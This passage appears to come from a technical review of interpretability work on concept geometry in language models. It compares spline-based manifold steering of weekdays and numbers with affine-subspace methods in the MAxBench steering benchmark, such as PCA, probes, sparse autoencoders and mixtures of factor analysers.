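They measured the effect as the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, so a negative number favours the new answer. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 for the circle fitted to these prompts and −2.01 for the one the autoencoder found. When they applied the same circles at layer 6, the fitted one no longer favoured the new answer (0.03), but the autoencoder's still did (−2.32). A circle fitted to one set of prompts at one layer can thus be too specific to that layer to reuse at another.

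They also set the two coordinates to points inside and outside the circle, up to twice its radius from the center. Mistral's answers indicated that it uses the angle to determine the day.

These experiments show that position on the circle can determine which starting day the model uses. They don't show whether the model then adds two days by moving around the circle. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, even though it represents them circularly.

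### Fitting a curve and moving along it

Engels and colleagues set activations to the points for single days on an idealised circle. Wurgaft and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the activations and moved along it in small steps, a method they call manifold steering. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four ordered concepts: weekdays, months, letters, and ages from 10 to 100. The prompts were again simple addition questions, such as "What day is two days after Monday?", and the activations came from layer 28 of 32 at the last token, where the model is about to answer.

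1. Group the activations by correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both belong to Wednesday.
2. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA.
3. Average each group, which gives one centroid per value.
4. Give each centroid a position u on the future curve. For letters and ages, u is the place in the order. For weekdays and months, the centroids already form a near-circle in the first two components, so u is the angle in that plane.
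5. Fit a cubic spline s(u) through the centroids. A cubic spline is a chain of short curves, one between each pair of neighbours, joined so that direction and bending match at every joint. It passes exactly through each centroid. For weekdays and months the last piece joins smoothly onto the first.
6. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, move u from one day's position to the other's, and at each step replace the activation's 64 components with the point s(u). The rest of the activation stays as it was.

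Ordinary steering between the same two days takes the straight line between their centroids. With t running from 0 to 1, the two paths are

straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

where h₀ and h₁ are the two centroids and u₀ and u₁ their positions on the curve.

If the seven days are equally spaced on a perfect circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 0.87 apart. A straight path between distant days passes far inside the circle. Tuesday and Friday are three steps apart, and the point halfway between them is only 0.22 from the centre. The nearest days to that point, Wednesday and Thursday, are both 0.81 away, which is almost the distance between neighbouring days. The model has probably never computed an activation like the one at that point. The problem nearly disappears between neighbours, since the halfway point from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre.

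Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve and along the straight line, with 50 steps on each, and averaged the results over 16 prompts. Along the curve, probability passed from each value to the next, so a path from Monday to Thursday went through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that are not neighbours, and near the middle of some paths the total probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single value.

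To measure this, they fitted a second curve through the model's unsteered answers, treating each answer as a list of probabilities over the values. They then added up the steered answers' distances from that curve along the whole path. The distance between two lists p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when the lists are identical and grows as they overlap less.

| Concept | Curved path | Straight path |
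|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.11 |
| Months | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 1.09 ± 0.06 |
| Letters | 2.42 ± 0.07 | 6.95 ± 0.27 |
| Ages | 5.21 ± 0.09 | 13.49 ± 0.29 |

The straight path strayed about 2.8 times as far as the curved one on average, but the two conditions also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The straight version replaced all of it, while the curved version replaced only 64 components and left the rest of the prompt's information in place. Some of the curved path's advantage may come from this difference, though the table cannot show how much.

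A second experiment avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues used an optimiser to search for activations that would make the model's answers pass smoothly from one value to another. The search began on the straight line between the values. For weekdays, it moved towards the fitted curve, and the resulting path matched the curve better than the straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 means the path lies exactly on the curve). Months and letters gave similar results, but the match for ages was weaker (0.47 against 0.24). The weekday result is the cleanest because, for the other three concepts, the optimisation also constrained the vectors to stay close to a set length, which may itself have pushed the path outwards.

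The distance between two values along the activation curve correlated almost perfectly with their distance along the curve of answers for weekdays, letters and ages (0.99 or more), and well for months (0.89). For ages, the correlation was only 0.36 when the distance between activations was measured in a straight line. The age curve evidently bends so much that ages far apart along it can be close in a straight line.

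The layout of a concept's values can also come from the prompt rather than from training. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B read long sequences of unrelated nouns such as "film" and "rain". Each noun had a hidden position on a five-by-five grid and was always followed by one of its neighbours on the grid. The activations for the nouns formed a curved sheet with the same layout as the grid. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a surface to this sheet and used it to change a noun's row without changing its column.

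All of these tests measure next-token predictions in prompts where the value itself is the answer. Sampling benchmarks such as MAxBench address the separate question of whether steering along the curve is also the best way to make a model bring weekdays into a story.

### Curves for estimates of a number

Some ordered quantities vary continuously, unlike the seven weekdays. To study one such case, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution, for example one with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. This model has a separate token for every integer from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a distribution over numbers. After about 100 numbers, this distribution closely matched the one the integers were drawn from. Sarfati and colleagues call the model's implicit estimate of the source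 distribution a belief.

As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a smooth, strongly bent curve. Varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed gave a second curve, at right angles to the first. Linear classifiers could recover the mean from the activations with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only for nearby means, so a single direction was adequate only for a short stretch of the curve.

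Steering that ignores the bend can change the distribution's width as well as its mean. Sarfati and colleagues steered the estimated mean from 300 to 500, first along the straight line from the centroid for 300 to the centroid for 700, then along a spline through the centroids in between. Both paths raised the mean as intended, so checking only the mean would not distinguish them. But the straight line also made the distribution much wider, while the spline kept the width close to 100.

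The wide distribution is not entirely artificial, though. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's estimate of the mean adjusted quickly, while its estimate of the spread first rose and then took about 300 tokens to settle. The model itself therefore leaves the curve as it moves between estimates, so a point off the curve may still resemble something the model computes.

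Sarfati and colleagues also could not reconstruct the activations for other combinations of mean and spread by adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the spread. This is evidence against the additive version of the linear representation hypothesis, at least for this pair of properties in this model.

### A ring or seven spokes

Unlike a mean, which can take intermediate values such as 450, weekdays have no value between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues noticed that their weekday circles consisted of seven clusters with nothing in between. When they gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activations shifted towards Tuesday, while "very early on Monday" shifted them towards Sunday. Together with the smooth results of manifold steering, this suggests that the weekday representations lie on a continuous ring.

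Gupta and colleagues challenged that reading. They fitted a closed spline through the seven weekday centroids, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, but steered much earlier, at layer 2, on the weekday's own token in sentences like "On Monday, she missed her train." To bring the activation a of a sentence about day s to a point on the curve, they added a difference:

x = a + s(u) − cₛ

where cₛ is the centroid for day s. They also steered to points inside and outside the loop, by scaling the distance from its centre.

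They first tested how the rest of the model responds. As they moved the activation round the loop at constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. They also measured local sensitivity, which is how much a tiny nudge at layer 2 changes the activation near the end of the network. Earlier work had found that nudges to ordinary activations have little effect, so low sensitivity may indicate that the model normally produces activations of that kind. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

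| Direction of the nudge | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the loop | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the days' space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

On a map of the whole region, the low-sensitivity areas in Llama extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, which is where the paper's title comes from.

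The large numbers in the table are all in the first row, and they show that the model switches abruptly from one day to the next. The table gives weaker evidence that the points between days are also unlike the model's ordinary activations. If they were, we would expect them to be more sensitive in every direction, but that difference is 12% in Llama and about zero in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues warn that nobody has yet established how reliably low sensitivity identifies ordinary activations. Part of the sevenfold pattern also comes from the weekday names among the possible next tokens, since removing those names weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it.

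In the second test, Gupta and colleagues checked whether time of day could fill the gaps between weekdays. In sentences such as "It was 3pm on Monday", 99.8% of the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the weekdays. They reproduced the small shifts towards neighbouring days, but these were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In a causal version of the test, they used sentences that break off before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A step of the same length along a direction from "early" to "late" outside the loop changed it by one to two hours.

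The other candidate was uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly each favoured one day. Less certain sentences gave activations nearer the centre of the loop, still lined up with one of the two days. With an even split between days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. This agrees with Wurgaft and colleagues, who found a separate weekday circle for each level of uncertainty in a larger Llama model. However, the clusters separate cleanly only for days two or three apart. The spokes for neighbouring days are too close together to tell whether activations line up with one of them, and the disputed stretches of the ring all lie between neighbouring days.

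Ordinary text did not fill the gaps between weekdays either. In 32,799 web excerpts that ended in a weekday, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the loop's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart. Gupta and colleagues swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the mean of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clusters remained. Most of the scatter therefore came from context shifting the whole loop, and very little from days drifting round it. A curve fitted to one set of sentences can thus be in the wrong place for another set, even if its shape is right. Adding the difference between two points on the curve to the activation, as in their formula, is less affected by this shift than replacing the activation with a point from the curve.

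Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the earlier arithmetic prompts. When they moved the starting day at layer 2, the output changed in steps, but when they moved the answer at layer 28, it changed smoothly. Close to the output, the activation translates almost directly into probabilities, so a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday gives probabilities halfway between them. After a change at layer 2, with 26 more layers to go, the model settles on one day or the other. The smooth transitions in manifold steering are real, but they are weak evidence that the model uses the points in between.

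Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The time-of-day experiment is convincing evidence against the most natural continuous reading, and the steps make discrete states likely more generally, at least in Llama and Mistral. However, they tested only weekdays. Years and ages have many more values, packed more closely, and the estimates in *The Shape of Beliefs* are continuous by construction, so none of those curves depends on the weekday result.

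The dispute matters less for steering than for interpretation. Nearly any point on the loop will make the model mention a weekday, because a point slightly past Monday still gives Monday. The centre is a poor target on both readings. If the spokes reading is right, stopping partway from Monday to Tuesday cannot steer the model to Monday evening.

### Why splines do not suit animals

Fitting a spline requires a position u for every centroid, which for weekdays or ages comes from their order. Wurgaft and colleagues list as a limitation that they relied on knowing in advance how the values of each concept relate to one another. For weekdays and months they could read u from the activations, but only because the centroids already formed a clear loop.

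Animals have no natural order for a curve through their centroids to follow. Even seven points allow 360 different closed loops, each connecting the same centroids in a different order. For weekdays, Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the shortest loop follows the calendar. One could also compute the shortest loop through fifty animals, but that would not make its order a natural one for animals, and a point between lion and the next animal would have no particular meaning. Sarfati and colleagues similarly argue that classifiers for cats, dogs, horses and raccoons should not vary smoothly from one class to the next, because the categories have no continuity between them.

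The standard procedure also needs the full list of values, with a centroid for each. That is easy for seven days and feasible for 91 ages, but no list of animals is complete. When the values are ordered, the curve can make up for a gap in the list. For example, without any sentences about Wednesday, the curve from Tuesday to Thursday would still pass near Wednesday's position. Animals have no such order, so if "giraffe" were missing from the list, the curve would pass near its position only by accident.

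Using more dimensions would not remove the difficulty. The surface fitted to the grid of nouns has two coordinates, but Wurgaft and colleagues took both from the known grid. For animals, someone would have to choose the coordinates, perhaps size and tameness, and the surface would then represent those properties. Fitting an affine subspace requires only the animals in the data, without coordinates or an order.

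## Collecting activations and fitting a direction, subspace or mixture

A flat geometry doesn't require the values to be ordered, so the same procedure works for animals and weekdays. The experimenter collects activations that carry the concept, then fits a direction, a subspace or a Gaussian distribution to them. Nine of the ten methods in MAxBench work this way, and the tenth fits a spline. Five of the nine centre their subspace on the same point and differ only in which directions they keep.

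### Sentences that stop before the word

Appapogu and colleagues collected activations for entities, their term for single instances such as Egypt or owl. For each entity, GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending with the entity's name, which the researchers then removed. For example, they cut "Egypt" from "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt" and used the activation at "is" as one of 100 points for Egypt.

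At that point the model has not processed the name, so the activation reflects what it is about to generate. This suits steering, which also acts on upcoming output. Gupta and colleagues instead steered weekdays at the weekday's own token, where the model has just processed the name.

The activation also reflects the sentence's other content, such as pyramids or Popeye (the clue for spinach). Averaging over 100 different sentences should remove most of that, but not what the sentences all share. The printed examples all read like quiz clues that stop just before the answer, so their mean activation probably also reflects being about to answer a quiz question, which is unrelated to countries.

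| Concept | Categories | Entities |
|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS | Mammals, reptiles, birds, amphibians, fish, insects | 30, five per category |
| COUNTRIES | Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, South America, Oceania | 30, five per category |
| VEHICLES | Road, rail, air, water | 21 |
| PLANTS | Trees, shrubs, herbs, climbers, creepers | 24 |
| DAYS | None | 7 |
| YEARS | None | Well-known years, such as 1492, 1776 and 1945 |

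So the 30 animals give 3,000 activations. The animal categories come from WordNet, and the plant categories are based on growth habits. GPT-5 helped group the countries and vehicles. Some of the groupings are odd. Pineapple and banana count as trees, and dinosaur is one of the five reptiles.

A seventh data set, whose sentences end in unrelated nouns such as king, rain and bread, serves as a control. Every subspace method will return a subspace for these nouns too, so finding a subspace is not evidence that a concept exists.

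Appapogu and colleagues recorded activations from one layer per model: layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of Gemma-3-1B, 53 of Gemma-3-27B and 27 of Qwen-3.5-4B. They chose middle-to-late layers because they expected information about meaning to be well formed there. The choice was also partly one of convenience, because they needed layers that already had a released sparse autoencoder.

### Whether the model knows the answer

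If the model cannot identify Egypt as the subject of the sentence, the activation contains little information about Egypt. Appapogu and colleagues therefore checked how often the entity's first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

| Model | ANIMALS | COUNTRIES | VEHICLES | PLANTS | DAYS | YEARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 70.7% | 89.2% | 70.1% | 66.8% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
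| Gemma-3-27B | 94.2% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.8% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 90.5% | 93.8% | 94.1% | 86.8% | 99.9% | 100% |

The paper describes the results as at least 70% throughout, but plants on Gemma-3-1B fall below that. The top-five criterion is also lenient. On ANIMALS, the same model's most probable token was right only 46.5% of the time, so for more than half of the sentences, the activation is labelled with an animal that was not the model's top prediction. The mean for "owl" in Gemma-3-1B will include some activations for which the model gave "hawk" or "eagle" a higher probability than "owl".

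Checking only whether the first token matches makes the most difference for YEARS. Gemma-3-1B's top token matched in 73.3% of cases, but the full year appeared in its next five tokens in only 37.5%. This is probably because the model writes years one digit at a time, so a "1" already counts as a match for 1776. The activation before that first digit may contain little information about which year is coming.

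### Ten incomplete versions of each concept

Appapogu and colleagues checked whether a recovered geometry extends to missing instances by fitting each method to ten incomplete versions of each concept that has categories. Five leave out a whole category, such as all the birds, and five leave out randomly chosen entities but keep every category. For DAYS and YEARS, which have no categories, they left out random values.

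Leaving out a category is the harder test because it affects both the centre and the directions. In the toy example of lion, owl and frog, a fit without the frog gives an offset of (4, 0, 0) and a single direction, (0, 1, 0). The frog, at (4, 0, 1), is then one unit from the nearest point on the fitted line. A fit without the owl would also give a line, because two animals are too few to determine a plane.

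The coverage of categories is slightly uneven. With only five versions, at least one of the six animal categories is never left out, and at least one of the four VEHICLES categories is left out more than once.

To choose the number of dimensions, Appapogu and colleagues tried ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for every method with an adjustable rank. They stopped at 4 for DAYS, which has only seven values.

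### A single direction from a contrast

The simplest method is the difference in means, which MAxBench calls DiffMean-r1 (for rank one). It needs positive examples, which contain the concept, and negative examples, which do not:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the two sets. Appapogu and colleagues scale d to length one and use the line through the origin in that direction, so the offset b is zero.

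The direction depends on the negatives. If they average to (0, 0, 0), the toy animals give d = (4, 0, ⅓), which points almost straight along the x axis, the one all animals share. If the negatives instead came from texts about plants, they might average to (3, 0, −1), because plants and animals have much in common. Then d would be (1, 0, 4/3), which points more along z than along x. Both directions are valid, but the first separates animals from everything else and the second separates them from plants. Appapogu and colleagues do not say where their negatives for this method came from, which makes the method's results harder to interpret.

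If the negatives were quiz clues too, subtracting their mean would also remove the part of the activations that comes from the quiz format, which the other methods can't do.

The second one-dimensional method, ReFT-r1, comes from AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues that MAxBench builds on. ReFT-r1 learns a direction by gradient descent and uses it both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. Training optimises the direction to make the model write text that contains the concept, and adds a sparsity penalty to keep the detector from responding everywhere.

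ReFT-r1 also needs different data: pairs of responses to the same instruction. For "Write one sentence about a busy city", GPT-5 wrote one sentence with pigeons circling above the buildings and another with only people and cars. ReFT-r1 is the only one of the nine methods that takes the model's output into account while fitting. The others use only activations, so moving along what they find may not change the text. Because ReFT-r1 also uses different data, a gap between it and another method may not be due to the algorithm.

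### Five bases around one centre

The five affine methods use positive examples only. All of them set the offset to the mean of the m activations collected for the concept:

b = μ = (1/m) Σ x⁽ⁱ⁾

The five differ only in the basis L, the k directions in which the subspace extends from that mean. Comparing any of them with DiffMean-r1 also changes the offset, the number of directions and the data.

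**Principal component analysis** (PCA) subtracts the mean from every activation and keeps the k directions along which the activations vary most. For the three toy animals, the first direction separates the lion from the owl, with a sum of squares of 2, and the second separates the frog from both, with a sum of squares of ⅔. With k = 1, PCA would drop the direction that separates the frog from the other two. PCA uses no labels within the concept, so it cannot distinguish variation between animals from variation between sentences about the same animal.

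**Factor analysis** also ignores the labels, but it separates shared variation from noise. It assumes that every activation arises as

x = μ + Lz + ε

where z is a list of k hidden factors, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and ε is noise that is independent in each coordinate. An iterative procedure (expectation-maximisation) alternates between estimating the factors and updating L, μ and the noise levels. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream jumps about from sentence to sentence, unrelated to all the others. PCA would spend a direction on it if the jumps were large enough, while factor analysis can treat them as that coordinate's own noise. It offers no protection against variation spread over many coordinates, such as the topic of the sentence.

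**DiffMean over pairs** is Appapogu and colleagues' extension of the difference in means to many values. They compute the mean activation μᵢ of each class and subtract every mean from every other:

dᵢⱼ = μᵢ − μⱼ

They stack these differences into a matrix and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the matrix, in order of strength. The first k become the basis. The classes are presumably entities rather than categories, since six categories could give no more than five independent directions and the benchmark goes up to 16. Thirty animals give 435 differences, but these span at most 29 dimensions. (VEHICLES is a tight fit. With one category missing, 15 or 16 entities remain, and their differences span at most 14 or 15 dimensions, so a sixteenth direction would have to be arbitrary.)

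The 435 differences lead to the same basis as PCA on the 30 means because, for K means, the sum over all pairs of (μᵢ − μⱼ)(μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ equals K times the sum of (μᵢ − μ̄)(μᵢ − μ̄)ᵀ, where μ̄ is their average. For the toy animals, the three pairwise differences have sums of squares of 6 and 2 along the two axes, three times the 2 and ⅔ that PCA found. So ordinary PCA differs from DiffMean over pairs only in that it also counts the variation among sentences about the same animal. If this variation is small compared with the differences between animals, or runs in the same directions, the two methods should give similar results.

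**The linear probe** is a classifier trained to predict the entity from the activation. It learns a matrix W with one column of weights per class, and the SVD of W gives the basis. The classifier's bias has one number per class, so it can't serve as an offset in activation space, and the method uses the mean instead.

A probe finds directions that separate the classes reliably, which may differ from those along which the class means are furthest apart. Suppose the mean activations for two animals differ by 2 along one axis and by 1 along another, and activations for sentences about the same animal have a standard deviation of 5 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. PCA picks the first axis almost exactly, and the difference in means is the vector (2, 1). A well-trained probe relies almost entirely on the second axis, which distinguishes the animals nearly every time. It is doubtful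 that this helps steering, because Sakata and colleagues found directions that worked well for reading off a category but badly for changing it, and probes are trained only to identify the category.

**The Schatten probe** adds a penalty that pushes the classifier towards fewer dimensions. Appapogu and colleagues write W as a product ABᵀ and penalise matching columns of A and B together. This approximates a penalty on the sum of W's singular values (the strengths of its directions in the SVD), each raised to a power p below 1. With p = 0.5, two singular values of 1 give a penalty of 2, but one singular value of 2 gives only about 1.4, so the penalty favours a few strong directions over many weak ones.

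The rank is then a result of training instead of a setting. To count the dimensions that matter, Appapogu and colleagues use the effective rank, which converts the singular values into shares pᵢ of their total and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two equal singular values give exactly 2. Singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give about 3.4, because the last two directions each count as less than a full dimension. The probe keeps that many of the strongest directions, and varying p from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a range of ranks.

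Differences between class means remove what all animals share, as in the toy example, and the other four bases can also miss this shared part. PCA and factor analysis subtract the mean first. For the probes, adding the same vector to every column of W does not change the predictions, so learning the shared part would not improve them.

### Choosing sparse autoencoder features

The remaining two methods learn from general text first and use the concept's data only to pick something out. Sparse autoencoders, with which Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle, compute a feature activation for each vector in a large dictionary:

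f(x) = ReLU(L_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features are off for any one x. To rebuild x, the autoencoder multiplies each feature's decoder vector by the feature's activation and adds up the results. Appapogu and colleagues used autoencoders that others had trained and released. The ones for the two Gemma models have about 65,000 features each.

To find the features for a concept, they ran positive and negative examples through the autoencoder and scored every feature with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

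MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP and FP count the positive and negative examples on which the feature is active, and FN and TN count those on which it is inactive. The score is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for a useless one. Whether a feature counts as active depends on a threshold, so they tried nine thresholds per feature and kept the best score. The decoder vectors of the k highest-scoring features then form the basis, with no offset.

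This criterion favours features that respond to the whole concept. Suppose there are 3,000 activations about animals and 3,000 about other things. A feature that is active on 80% of the animal activations and 10% of the others scores 0.70. A feature that detects only owls, and detects them perfectly, scores 0.13 because it misses the other 29 animals. The selected features should therefore distinguish animals from other subjects well, but they may contain little of the information that distinguishes one animal from another, which is needed for varied output.

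### Tiled curves in sparse autoencoders

Selecting a few features would work best if a few features held the whole concept. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) investigated whether they do in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, mostly for concepts with continuous or ordered values. They distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a curve:

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of features is active everywhere on the curve, and their decoder vectors span the flat space that contains it.
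- In *shattering*, each feature covers its own stretch of the curve, so that one is active for Monday and another for Thursday.
- In *dilution*, many redundant features overlap, and no small group accounts for the curve.

They prove that capture is possible if the dictionary contains k vectors spanning the curve's k-dimensional space and no two vectors in the dictionary have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more. For a circle in a plane, the limit is ⅓. Seven vectors spaced evenly round that circle, one per day of the week, would exceed this limit, since neighbours have a cosine of 0.62. The theorem also assumes an idealised way of choosing the active features, which a trained encoder only approximates.

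In an artificial test with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, an autoencoder came closest to capturing the shapes when it could use about four features per data point. It mixed unrelated shapes together when it could use fewer, and diluted them when it could use more.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the layer MAxBench uses for this model, and none achieved capture. For each curve, they added features one at a time, in order of how much each improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Individual features responded to single weekdays. For calendar years, most autoencoders had some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade.

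All the information is present, but no small set of features contains it. This is a problem for a method that keeps only the best few features. MAxBench keeps at most four for DAYS, so if each weekday had its own feature, at least three days would have none. Selecting by MCC makes it more likely that the four are general weekday features, which would not distinguish one day from another.

A better selection might look for features that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues record only whether each feature is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fit a model from physics, the Ising model:

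P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each feature is active on its own, so the couplings Jᵢⱼ describe direct relations between pairs. The coupling is positive when features jointly span a curve, because they tend to be active together, and negative when features divide a curve between them, because they exclude one another. A strong coupling of either sign therefore suggests that the features belong to a group. In Llama, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found an unexpected group that encodes the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

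They also report that the cosine similarity of decoder vectors, which Engels and colleagues used to group features, did not separate the groups. It may be too early to discard this measure, because the comparison covered only nine features (three each for colours, days and temperature) and grouping by cosine similarity did find the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral. Co-activation, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, did about as well as the Ising couplings.

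One of their results supports how MAxBench uses the features once it has them. Projecting the original activations onto the span of a group's decoder vectors was the most faithful of several ways to recover the geometry from the group. If the group is right, its span may be right even where the individual features are hard to interpret.

### A mixture of local clouds

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to general text in *From Directions to Regions*. Their local clouds come from a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which amounts to a separate factor analysis for each of thousands of regions:

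x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here k indexes the region (not the rank), μₖ is its centroid, and the columns of Wₖ, called loadings, are the directions in which activations vary within it. They started from K-means, which sorts points into K clusters around K centres. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centroids, loadings, noise and region sizes together, to make 100 million activations from the Pile (a large collection of general text) as probable as possible. They trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

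The regions varied in breadth. A narrow one in Llama centred on the token "National", and its loadings separated sports leagues from committees. A broad one covered film and book genres. Its centroid promoted words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom", while separate loadings promoted fantasy, television and spy stories. This is close to the structure a multinomial concept requires, which is a centre for the whole concept and directions for its values.

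To find the region for a concept, one needs to know which region an activation belongs to. The responsibility Rₖ(x) is the probability that x came from region k, given the region's size and how well its cloud fits x. Responsibilities sum to 1 over all regions. Appapogu and colleagues trained their own mixtures with 9,000 regions and scored each region by

sₖ = (mean of Rₖ over positives) − (mean of Rₖ over negatives)

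They kept the highest-scoring region and used its centroid as the offset and its loadings as the basis. MFA therefore also produces an affine subspace, but its centre comes from general text.

Keeping a single region, as the selection in MAxBench does, is risky for a concept as broad as ANIMALS. If the six categories of animal had a region each, none could score above about 0.17, and the selected region might contain only birds. Shafran and colleagues conclude that a concept often extends over a group of nearby regions. They examined 670 regions with the three nearest neighbours of each, and asked a language model how many neighbours shared the region's theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Emotions, for example, took up several adjacent regions, including ones for happiness and surprise.

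Shafran and colleagues evaluated their method on a benchmark that tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a given variable and change the model's answer by intervening there. The variable might be the continent, country or language associated with an entity. In the MCQA task, it is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The last two columns show supervised methods. DBM learns which existing coordinates to keep, and DAS learns a new subspace for the task.

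| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
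| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the sparse autoencoder on every task and the best supervised method on continents. It had help, because Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own training data and used DBM to choose among the centroids and loadings. The most useful result for multinomial concepts comes from repeating the Gemma test with centroids only. Accuracy on continent, language and country hardly changed (86, 64 and 59), while accuracy on MCQA fell from 80 to 39. An activation's region was enough to determine a continent or a country, but not the position of an answer.

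They also steered with 250 randomly chosen centroids or features per setting and had a language model judge the text for concept and fluency. Moving activations towards an MFA centroid gave about twice the median score of sparse autoencoder features on Gemma and about a third more on Llama, though not at Llama's layer 8. ReFT-r1 and prompting did better than both. In this test, each centroid or feature only had to produce text matching its own description. In MAxBench, the concept is chosen in advance, so the result also depends on finding the right region or features.

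### Labels, cost and stability

| Method | Labels | Negative examples | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean-r1 | Concept present or absent | Yes | Two averages |
| ReFT-r1 | Concept present or absent | Yes, as paired responses | Gradient descent through the model |
| PCA | None within the concept | No | One SVD |
| Factor analysis | None within the concept | No | Iterative fit for each rank |
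| DiffMean over pairs | Entity | No | One average per entity and an SVD |
| Linear probe | Entity | No | A classifier and an SVD |
| Schatten probe | Entity | No | A classifier for each value of p and an SVD |
| Sparse autoencoder | To select features | To select features | A dictionary, often already available |
| MFA | To select a region | To select a region | A mixture for each rank |

PCA and factor analysis are unsupervised in that they don't need labels for which animal each sentence is about, but they still need someone to collect sentences that are only about animals. Not needing labels is no advantage in MAxBench, because GPT-5 wrote every sentence for a known entity. It would help someone who had only unlabeled texts about animals.

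A more substantial advantage of the affine methods is that they don't need negative sentences, since the choice of negatives can change the direction a lot. But the offset keeps everything the positive sentences have in common, including the quiz format.

Once the activations have been collected, the methods based on averages and SVD need little computation. They require no training, and a single SVD serves every rank because the first four directions of the rank-16 basis form the rank-4 basis. MFA needs much more computation. Appapogu and colleagues trained a separate mixture for each rank, five per model. At rank 16, a mixture of 9,000 regions contains 153,000 vectors, with one centroid and sixteen loadings per region. This computation is easier to justify if many concepts share the same mixture. Existing sparse autoencoders need no further training, but they are available only for certain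 layers.

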